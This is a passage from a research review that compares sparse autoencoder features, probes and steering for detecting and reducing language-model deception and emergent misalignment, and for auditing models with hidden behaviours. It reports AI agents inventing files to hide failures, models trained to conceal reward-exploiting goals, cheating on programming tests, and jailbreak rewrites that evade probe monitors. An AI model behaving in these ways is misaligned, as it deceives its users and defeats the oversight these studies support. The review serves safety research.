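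Their other steering method would have seemed to have no useful effect if they had tested it only at strength 1. They took the difference between the average activations for recognised and missed dangers and added it at the last token. At strength 1, this corrected 5 misses and spoiled 5 correct answers, while a random direction corrected 7 misses. At strength 10, it corrected 19 misses and spoiled only 4 correct answers.

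### Features that track the role or the topic

The Among Us features may track the impostor's role rather than its lies, and Kumar provides clear evidence that probes can have the same flaw. The study's "deceptive" prompts told Gemma 3 to answer factual questions falsely, but in 29% to 41% of these examples the model may have given the correct answer anyway. The probe scored these almost exactly like successful lies. Its AUROC was 0.998 for lies and 0.999 for correct answers with the 4B model, and 1.000 and 0.998 with the 27B model. The probe detected the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention that the model failed to carry out, rather than whether the answer was false.

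Steering with such a direction could still work if the model needed it to follow the instruction. It could also have no effect, because the instruction remains in the prompt, or it could increase a different kind of deception. The same 27B probe had an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset in which the model's answer contradicts what it seems to believe. Honest answers in that dataset usually scored as more deceptive than deceptive ones, so steering against the probe's direction might make the model more likely to lie.

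### A case in which steering reduced deception

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, report a much better result. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not complete properly, such as when a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could admit the problem or hide it, perhaps by inventing the file. The prompt did not tell it to deceive.

For each of five types of task, the researchers subtracted the average activation in deceptive runs from the average in honest runs, then averaged the five differences to get a direction. They used only steps before the agent revealed whether it would be honest or deceptive. A detector then flagged runs that seemed likely to become deceptive, and the researchers added the direction at every layer while the model generated text.

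The detector flagged 264 of 500 test runs. Of the 216 that would have been deceptive without steering, 121 (56%) became honest and 7 became invalid. But 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have been honest became deceptive. Over the whole test set, the share of deceptive runs fell from 50% to 27%. A steering strength of 2.0 produced the most honest runs, while 2.5 produced more invalid outputs.

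The paper does not report a comparison with random directions, so some of these changes may have come from disturbing the model in any way. The 13 honest runs that turned deceptive (27%) give a rough idea of how many. The 56% that changed as intended is about twice that, which suggests that the choice of steering direction mattered.

This test differed from the failed ones in nearly every way that might matter. The direction came from the agent's own behaviour on the same types of task rather than from its role. The prompt gave no explicit reason to lie, and the researchers edited every layer and tried several strengths. The result is good evidence that steering can reduce some deception, but it can't show which differences made the steering work.

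### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would start with a model in one fixed role that sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. Researchers would find an SAE feature and a probe direction that separate its lies from its honest answers. They would then take a run in which the model lies and replace its whole activation at one layer and token with the activation from an honest run (*activation patching*). If the swap stops the lie, information that controls the lie passes through that point. They could then check how much of the effect remains when they transfer only the feature or only the probe direction.

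Researchers would also add the feature to honest runs, vary its strength, and repeat the tests with a prompt that gives the model a weaker reason to lie. Adding the feature matters because the model can contain two copies of it, each enough to cause a lie. Removing only one copy would then change nothing, because the other would still cause the lie, but adding either copy to an honest run would produce a lie.

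| Explanation | Result that would support it | Also applies to probe directions? |
|---|---|---|
| The feature tracks role or topic | It cannot separate lies from honest answers within one role | Yes |
| The information is decodable but not causal | Patching the whole activation stops the lie, but neither adding nor removing the feature has an effect | Yes |
| The model has other copies | Adding the feature causes lies, but removing it does not stop them unless other copies are removed too | Yes |
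| The prompt restores the reason to lie | The same edit works when the prompt's reason is weaker | Yes |
| The strength was wrong | Lying falls at some strength at which the text stays coherent, and random directions do less | Yes |
| The SAE misses the information | Patching only the SAE's error term stops the lie | No |

Most of these problems would remain if researchers steered with a probe instead of an SAE feature. A probe isn't limited to the features the SAE learned, but its direction may depend even more on accidental differences in the labelled data.

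The experiment would be large but feasible. Testing five strengths, two levels of motive and three kinds of direction (feature, probe and random) would take 30 conditions. With roughly 400 answers per condition, the number estimated earlier for the Among Us test, the experiment would need about 12,000 answers.

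## Can sparse autoencoder features steer safety-relevant behaviour at all?

SAE features can steer at least one kind of safety-relevant behaviour. In GPT-4o and four smaller open models, changing a single feature made a normal model give malicious answers, or made a malicious one behave almost normally. The evidence that SAE features can reduce lying is much weaker. Most steering research instead tests whether a model can be made to bring up an ordinary topic, such as baseball, and SAE features have a mixed record even on that easier task.

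### Steering towards ordinary topics

AxBench's steering task tests whether a method can make Gemma 2 work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generated answers to ten instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and scored the method on the other five. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged over two layers each of the 2B and 9B models.

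| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its auto-label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |
| Fitted linear probe | 0.098 |

SAE features steered the model better than the fitted probe but worse than the difference in means, and prompting did far better than all three. For safety, the comparison with prompting matters less than it seems, because steering would be most useful on a model that can't be trusted to follow its prompt.

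The two SAE rows show that choosing features with labelled examples made them much better detectors but slightly lowered their steering score. Bad auto-labels therefore can't be the whole reason for the low steering scores, since even features that demonstrably responded to the right concept were poor at producing it.

ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can both detect a concept and steer a model towards it. It learns one vector w and uses its dot product with the activation h, w·h, to measure how strongly the concept is present. During training, it also adds a multiple of w to the activations and adjusts w to make responses containing the concept more probable. SAE training does not optimise features for detection or steering. ReFT-r1's detection AUROC was 0.938, about the same as the best methods, and its steering score was more than three times that of the SAE features.

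### Why later studies got higher scores

Part of the difference comes from how researchers apply the steering. Even before filtering by output score, Arad and colleagues scored 0.10 higher than AxBench at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.25 higher at layer 31, using the same concepts. They set the steering strength relative to the most active feature on the prompt, whereas AxBench set it relative to the steered feature's highest activation. Their method also drops the SAE's error term. It isn't clear from their results which of these differences mattered.

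Jørgensen and Hansen got a larger improvement by changing which features they steered and how they labelled them. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and counted a feature as predicting a post's topic if the share of the post's tokens on which it was active exceeded a threshold. They then used the F1 score to measure how well each feature matched each tag. This score is high only if the feature is active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They adjusted the scores so that common and rare tags could be compared. After discarding tags with little data and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

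On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA models, which had scored around 0.6, but prompting still did better. The paper's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which is true of baselines such as the difference in means but not of prompting, the simplest one.

The setup of the comparison with LoRA also favours the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from AxBench, where the concepts were Neuronpedia's labels, instead of training new LoRA models on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting's scores also rose when they tested it on the tags, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to follow than an automatically generated label. LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

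Differences in how the steering strength was chosen are unlikely to explain much. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that AxBench used one strength for all features while they chose one for each, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept. A more informative result is that Jørgensen and Hansen roughly reproduced AxBench's low scores when they steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels. The features chosen by their pipeline did better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the pipeline found features that steer better as well as giving them better labels.

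This result favours SAEs, but it doesn't transfer easily to deception. Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best-matched pairs and ignore every topic for which the SAE had no good feature, whereas AxBench fixed its concepts in advance. Someone who wants to make a model more honest also has a fixed target, and good features for other topics don't help if the SAE has no suitable feature for honesty.

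### Do easily interpreted features steer better?

Features with clear meanings are a natural choice for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three small models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's scoring on 100 features from each SAE.

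They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Take every pair of SAEs and check whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Without ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was clear only in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token.

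The researchers then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they settled on, confidence depends only on p, the probability of the likeliest token:

C = −log p

They amplify one feature, measure how much C changes, and favour features that cause large changes in either direction. If the probability of the most likely token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, C falls from 0.69 to 0.11.

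| Features used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| High output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Large change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting by confidence raised the scores by 41%, 37% and 13% over selecting by output score. The 52.52% in the abstract is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers evaluated several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best.

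Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance nearly disappeared (τ = 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero). This result compares whole SAEs, so a feature's own clarity may still affect how well it steers. But it suggests that clear labels alone are not enough reason to choose an SAE for steering.

Selection by confidence may help with deception because it doesn't need a list of words that the feature should promote. But a large change in confidence shows only that the feature affects the model's next-token prediction. Researchers would still have to test whether steering with the feature makes the model more honest.

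### The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

The best evidence for steering a safety-relevant behaviour comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it malicious in general. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after it was trained on code with security holes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

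They looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and measure how much each feature's average activation increases.
2. Take the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steer the original model with each one at a fixed strength.
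3. For the features that produce the most malicious answers, adjust the strength so that at most 10% of the output is incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effects.
4. Read the texts that most activate these ten features to find out what they respond to.

The third step matters because the researchers chose features by their effect on the model's output. Among Us and Secret Agenda instead started from features that separated two sets of text or had promising labels, and then tried to steer with them.

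The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

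Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire made it give incorrect information. "Misalignment" here means expressing an intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts, so a model could become less misaligned by this measure without becoming more truthful.

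The toxic persona feature could be used to detect misalignment as well as steer it. Its average activation rose in every misaligned model the researchers examined and perfectly separated these models from the aligned ones. In some experiments it rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model gave any malicious answers on the main test. Unlike the Among Us test, however, this kind of detection shows whether fine-tuning has changed a model, which is an easier task than showing which of its statements are lies.

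The limit on incoherence is one control, and the tested features that did not make the final ten provide some comparison. But all 1,000 tested features had become more active after harmful training, so they are not a random sample of the dictionary.

Fine-tuning can also reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. For a developer who can retrain the model, this may be more practical than steering it every time it runs.

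### The same test on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, with a better control for subject matter. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful medical, legal or security answers and another on good answers from the same field, then looked for features that were more active in the harmful copy. A feature that responds to medicine in general should rise equally in both copies, so this comparison would exclude it.

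Most of the 200 features with the largest increases in activation seemed unrelated to harm. The researchers used the auto-labels to pick out features about jailbreaks, manipulation, deception, sarcasm and similar subjects, and features for safety and refusal that had become less active. This left 126 candidates across the four models. They steered normal models with each candidate, sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was reasonably coherent, and allowed no more than 10% incoherent answers at the chosen steering strength.

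| Model | Features that induced misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers with steering | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

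The last column shows the highest value across the three fields for each model. (A summary table in the paper gives slightly lower maximums for Llama and Qwen than the paper's results by field.) In both Gemma models, steering with one feature produced more misaligned answers than fine-tuning on harmful data did. Gemma 3 sometimes called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it occasionally added that they were hypothetical.

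To check that these effects were specific, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same 200 that had increased most. At the best strengths that kept the output coherent, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% of the time in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with averages of 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the selected features. The researchers tried more strengths for promising features, which gave the selected features some advantage, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The paper's main comparison does not give a corresponding figure for Gemma 3, the model with the most dramatic result.

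Only 25 of the 126 selected features induced misalignment. The rest failed even though they had plausible labels and most had become more active after harmful training. The change in a feature's activation did not predict how well it steered. Labels helped narrow the search, but the researchers had to steer with each feature to find the ones that induced misalignment. A study that tries five features labelled "deception" and sees no effect may have tried too few.

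### Reducing misalignment

Making a normal model malicious is a good test of whether a feature affects behaviour, but safety requires making a malicious model normal. Vetter and colleagues tried to repair the misaligned models in two ways: subtracting features that had induced misalignment, and adding features that harmful training had suppressed. Both methods could work very well. These are some of the best results from adding suppressed features to the models trained on harmful medical answers.

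| Model | Feature added | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant role claims | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Safety consent warning | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty markers | 27.5% | 1.3% |

For Llama, misaligned answers fell from about 55 in 240 to 4. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniacal declarations also brought the misalignment rate close to 1% in all three fields. Models trained on harmful security answers were harder to correct.

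Features that induced misalignment were not always good at removing it. The strongest inducing features in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently repair those models across the three fields. This is unsurprising, because adding a feature can induce a behaviour in a new way, while subtracting it helps only if the model is already using that feature to produce the behaviour. For example, subtracting a feature for gender morality may not do much to a model that became power-seeking through fine-tuning, even if adding that feature can make a normal model sound extreme.

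The evidence for repair also has weaker controls than the evidence for inducing misalignment. The random-feature control covered only whether steering could make normal models malicious, so it doesn't show how often an arbitrary direction would disrupt a malicious persona. Neither kind of repair lowered the share of incoherent answers, which suggests that the steering acted on misalignment specifically. But a coherence check would miss other side effects, such as a loss of medical knowledge or a tendency to add warnings to harmless answers.

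The misalignment score also comes from eight general questions. A model that no longer gives misaligned answers to them may still give the harmful medical advice it was trained on. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar when they used fine-tuning to repair models. A model repaired with good health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than one repaired with secure code. The health advice seemed to reduce general misalignment more than it reduced the original insecure coding.

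### Why a persona may be easier to steer than a lie

A malicious persona has a recognisable style that stays much the same whatever the question. Steering suits this kind of behaviour because it adds the same direction to the activations each time. It suits honesty less well because the honest answer depends on the facts, as the ablations by Tiwari and colleagues showed.

The prompts also differ. The questions used to test emergent misalignment, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, do not require a malicious answer, so a model that loses its malicious persona can go back to answering as an ordinary assistant. That is harder for an impostor in Among Us, because its prompt still rewards lying. A fairer comparison would steer against the toxic persona feature while the prompt told the model to be malicious.

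The persona results nevertheless show that some SAE features affect behaviour, which weakens the interpretation of the failed tests that these features are only correlates. Berg and colleagues (2025) also report an effect closer to lying, in which deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in both failed tests, affect how truthful its answers are. This need not contradict the failed tests, since a model can become more accurate on factual questions and still lie in a game where it has a reason to.

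Success also depends on whether steering is meant to induce bad behaviour or reduce it, so the table separates the two. It also includes the supervised direction that Li and colleagues used on agents hiding their failures.

| Behaviour and model | Method | Result | Random directions tested? | Check on output quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers induced, four open models | SAE features | Up to 62% misaligned | Yes, with figures for three models | At most 10% incoherent |
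| Malicious answers reduced, same models | SAE features | Down to 1–3% in the best cases | Only for inducing | Incoherence measured |
| Lying induced, Llama 3.3 70B in Secret Agenda | SAE feature | Lies on some prompts that had not produced them | No | Informal |
| Lying reduced, same model in two hidden-role games | SAE features | No reliable reduction | No | Text broke down under strong steering |
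| Concealment reduced, Qwen3-14B agents | Difference in means | Deceptive runs fell from 50% to 27% | None reported | Invalid runs counted |

The two rows on reducing lies and concealment can't show that supervised directions are better than SAE features, because the models, tasks and motives all differ. To compare them directly, researchers could steer the agents with a large set of SAE features, keep those that reduce concealment on one group of tasks, and test them against the supervised direction on a different group. OpenAI used a similar method to search for persona features, but targeted malicious answers.

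## When is a sparse autoencoder worth its extra cost?

An SAE is seldom worth the extra resources when researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it, because a probe detects it at least as well with far fewer resources. An SAE is more likely to be worthwhile when researchers don't know what they are looking for, which could be an accidental cue in a dataset or a model's hidden goal. Even then, methods that need fewer resources often find the same thing.

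### Where the cost comes from

Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 entries, so a linear probe has 3,584 weights and one constant. A Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features has an encoder row and a decoder column for each feature, each with 3,584 weights. The total is 2 × 16,384 × 3,584, or about 117 million weights, roughly 33,000 times as many as the probe has.

Most of these weights don't matter at run time. The strength of one ReLU feature depends on one encoder row, so computing it takes 3,584 multiplications, the same as the probe. A classifier on 128 features needs about 460,000. Even the whole encoder needs only 59 million, while Gemma itself needs about 9 billion for each token. (A TopK SAE always needs the whole encoder.)

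An SAE takes extra compute and work before it is used, first to train it and then to choose and check its features. AxBench trained its probes on 144 examples per concept, while OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o needed more than 140 billion tokens. Ready-made SAEs such as Gemma Scope avoid most of the training, and Neuronpedia provides labels and example texts for their features. If the available SAE was not trained on chat data, fine-tuning it on chats may be enough. Smith and colleagues found that this worked about as well for their probes as training a new SAE on chats.

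Suppose that training an SAE costs S, finding and checking a feature for one concept costs f, and labelling data and fitting a probe for one concept costs p. For n concepts, the SAE is cheaper if

S + nf < np, or n > S/(p − f) when p is larger than f

If building an SAE takes 200 days of work (S), and each concept takes five days with a probe (p) and three with an SAE feature (f), the SAE starts saving time after 100 concepts. With a ready-made SAE, S is close to zero, so any saving per concept is enough. But f can easily be as large as p, because choosing a feature reliably and measuring its false positive rate takes labelled examples much like those a probe needs. In that case, using the SAE for known concepts never saves enough time to make up for building it.

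### Known targets and unknown ones

That calculation assumes the researcher can name the concepts in advance. Researchers can't label examples of a problem they haven't thought of, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the case for SAEs is strongest in this situation. They argue that the negative results come from tasks where a concept is the input, such as detecting the names of basketball players or steering a model towards flattery, and the positive results from tasks where a concept is the output, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

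In a study of which headlines get more clicks, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

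Errors also do less harm in this kind of work, because once someone has named the concept, they can check the headlines for it directly, without the SAE. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines is a bad detector, but it can still suggest a correct hypothesis.

The steering results fit the argument. The OpenAI team found the toxic persona feature without naming a concept in advance, while the failed tests in Among Us and Secret Agenda targeted deception from the start.

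However, Peng and colleagues based their distinction between known and unknown concepts on results that were already public, and it has not been tested as a prediction. They also acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could accept the distinction and still see little reason for more SAE research. Deception involves both kinds of concept. Whether a model is lying is a known question with labelled examples, but what a particular model is hiding, and why, may be unknown.

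### Finding faults in a dataset

The clearest practical use so far is debugging a probe's data. Smith and colleagues looked for features whose average strength differed most between their harmful and harmless prompts. One of the features that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team doubts it would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless it had read the data by hand.

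The SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model under study, because the flaw it is used to find is in the data. For example, a researcher could check a set of lies by running it through Gemma 2 with a Gemma Scope SAE before training a probe on a much larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One SAE feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers reached the same conclusion without an SAE by running an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, where punctuation scored highest.

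They also found wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An SAE feature that responded to bad grammar was active on many sentences labelled as grammatical, most of which were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Logistic regression found such errors too. The single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but that comparison favours any method that depends less on the labels. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would be wrong on all of these sentences, and random guessing would be right on about half. Across all the sentences, the two methods were about equally accurate.

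SAEs may still save time. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that finding these faults was considerably easier with SAEs and Neuronpedia. They also expect the simpler method to miss the second or third most important cue. For example, if a probe's direction reflects mostly punctuation and, to a lesser extent, topic, its highest-scoring texts may show only punctuation, while a list of SAE features can show both.

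A sparse autoencoder could help deception researchers find hidden differences between honest and dishonest examples, which are a constant problem in the field. For example, the top features in the insider-trading test by DeLeeuw and colleagues are better evidence of differences in format and vocabulary than of the model's ethics.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

An audit is closer to true discovery because the auditor doesn't know what the model is hiding. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, four teams examined a model that had been trained to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it and to conceal that objective. Three of the teams found the objective, and their methods included SAEs, prompting attacks and searches of the training data. The exercise therefore shows that SAEs can be part of a successful audit, but it doesn't show how much they add.

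In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual tools contributed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, the stronger of which also penalised confessions.

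The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in each condition it received one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. They had another language model write many varied prompts, and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped less:

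- On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models that had learned from conversations with the same weaker training, they made almost no difference.
- On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

SAEs gave little benefit on any of these types of model. They did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, some of which concerned AI governance. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example from hundreds of combinations of model and tool, and the agent identified the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with prompting tools.

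A relevant feature may not be enough to expose cheating. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The SAE tool returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general coding questions and never tried the situation that would have exposed the cheating.

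Some of the weakness may come from the agent or the way it received the features. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the SAE tool showed it features from only 50 general prompts. Human auditors might do better with the same features, but their time is expensive too, and an auditor with a fixed budget would have to do less prompting in order to study the features.

### What developers use in production

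Google has put probes into its public Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. A probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the same text. None of the 16 classifiers in the paper's main comparison uses SAE features.

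The simplest linear probe did badly because it averages its scores over every token, and a short attack hidden in a very long prompt hardly changes that average. Suppose ten consecutive attack tokens each score 5 and the other 900,000 tokens score −1. The average is almost exactly −1. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which would be 5 in this example.

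| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

Taking a maximum is risky because a long prompt has many chances to produce one high score, as the second row shows. The selected probe also runs its input through a small neural network first, so part of its improvement comes from non-linearity. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

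Combining a probe with a language model produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results concern harmful requests, where the evidence is in the user's text, so they are better evidence about the cost of monitoring than about detecting lies.

Anthropic uses SAEs mainly to investigate its models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools for Anthropic's alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used them to monitor training. According to *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on that system card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts and checked them with features for reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being evaluated. The companion notes in *White-Box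 Interpretability* report that the SAE read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and had features for subjects such as avoiding suspicion and bypassing security.

Training an SAE makes most economic sense when one dictionary covers many concepts, the developer can afford to train it, and investigators can follow up anything odd. This case meets those conditions, but it doesn't show that the deception features detected deception better than a probe would have.

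### Tools that describe activations in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is also a newer alternative to SAEs for discovery. It replaces the list of feature strengths with an English description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). One language model turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and nobody has to label a dictionary afterwards.

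*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) while training Claude Opus 4.8. They found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. In an investigation of Mythos Preview, NLA descriptions presented the model's removal of evidence as an attempt to avoid detection.

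Bazzani and Mossing also tested NLAs on Qwen3-8B in clerical tasks with a broken tool. When the model silently invented a result, some descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records". This test was too noisy to compare versions of the method. Another test was to detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design improved the results much.

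A description can also be false even when the activation can be reconstructed from it. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) often contain false claims, although brief extra training reduced them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the text could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

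NLAs also take a lot of compute to run, because a language model has to write a description for each activation. Running them on every token of a long transcript is therefore impractical. Averaging activations over a passage takes less compute, and it made invented results easier to spot as long as the passage contained only the invention. Training a new NLA for each fine-tuned model would take more resources than the audit, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), but an existing one can still be useful. When one was applied unchanged to models with a secret word, its descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs detected emergent misalignment better than a method without access to activations, but not better than the best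 methods for comparing two models.

### Choosing a method

Someone with hundreds or thousands of labelled lies should train a probe that uses raw activations from many tokens. The public FIBS dataset from Hollinsworth and colleagues can add variety. A ready-made SAE is worth using here to look for accidental cues in the data.

Before trusting the probe, the reader should leave one type of lie out of training and set the threshold on honest examples from the setting where the probe will run. The share of the left-out lies that the probe catches at that threshold matters more than its AUROC on the types it was trained on. If the probe flags none of 300 new honest examples, its false positive rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would give that result only about 5% of the time. The reader should also run the same test on a classifier that reads only the text.

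With only 20 lies and 20 honest answers, it makes sense to ask the model directly whether it lied, or to use a probe trained on a larger dataset. Choosing principal components by their descriptions may also help. Adding SAE features takes little extra work if they already exist, but searching thousands of them with so few labels is risky. If 16,384 useless features were all active often enough to score, the best would reach an AUROC of about 0.85 by chance.

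So this reader should choose a method using descriptions or other people's data, and save the 40 examples for one final test. A single useless detector would reach 0.65 on them about 5% of the time, so a score of 0.7 is only weak evidence. A score of 0.9 would be much stronger evidence, provided the lies and honest answers don't differ in some other obvious way.

For an audit of an unfamiliar model, varied prompting should come first, because it found more hidden behaviours than SAEs did and doesn't require access to activations. If an SAE or NLA already exists for the model or a close relative, auditors can use it to generate further hypotheses. Training a new one is hard to justify for a single audit, but may be reasonable for a developer that will examine the same model many times.

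An auditor should test a hypothesis by checking whether it predicts what the model does. If the features suggest a bias against AI regulation, the auditor should write new questions about AI laws and about similar laws in other fields, then compare the model's answers with those of a reference model. A feature that is just as active in the reference model is weak evidence that the audited model is biased.

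To change a model's behaviour, a reader should try prompting and fine-tuning before steering. If steering is still needed, a difference-in-means vector computed from examples of the actual behaviour is a sensible starting point. SAE features are worth adding when there is time to steer with hundreds of them and choose among them by their measured effect, as the OpenAI team did, rather than picking a few by label.

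That reader should then measure how often the model lies with and without the change, on tasks not used to choose it, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. The test must include honest answers as well as lies. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have, and the auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.
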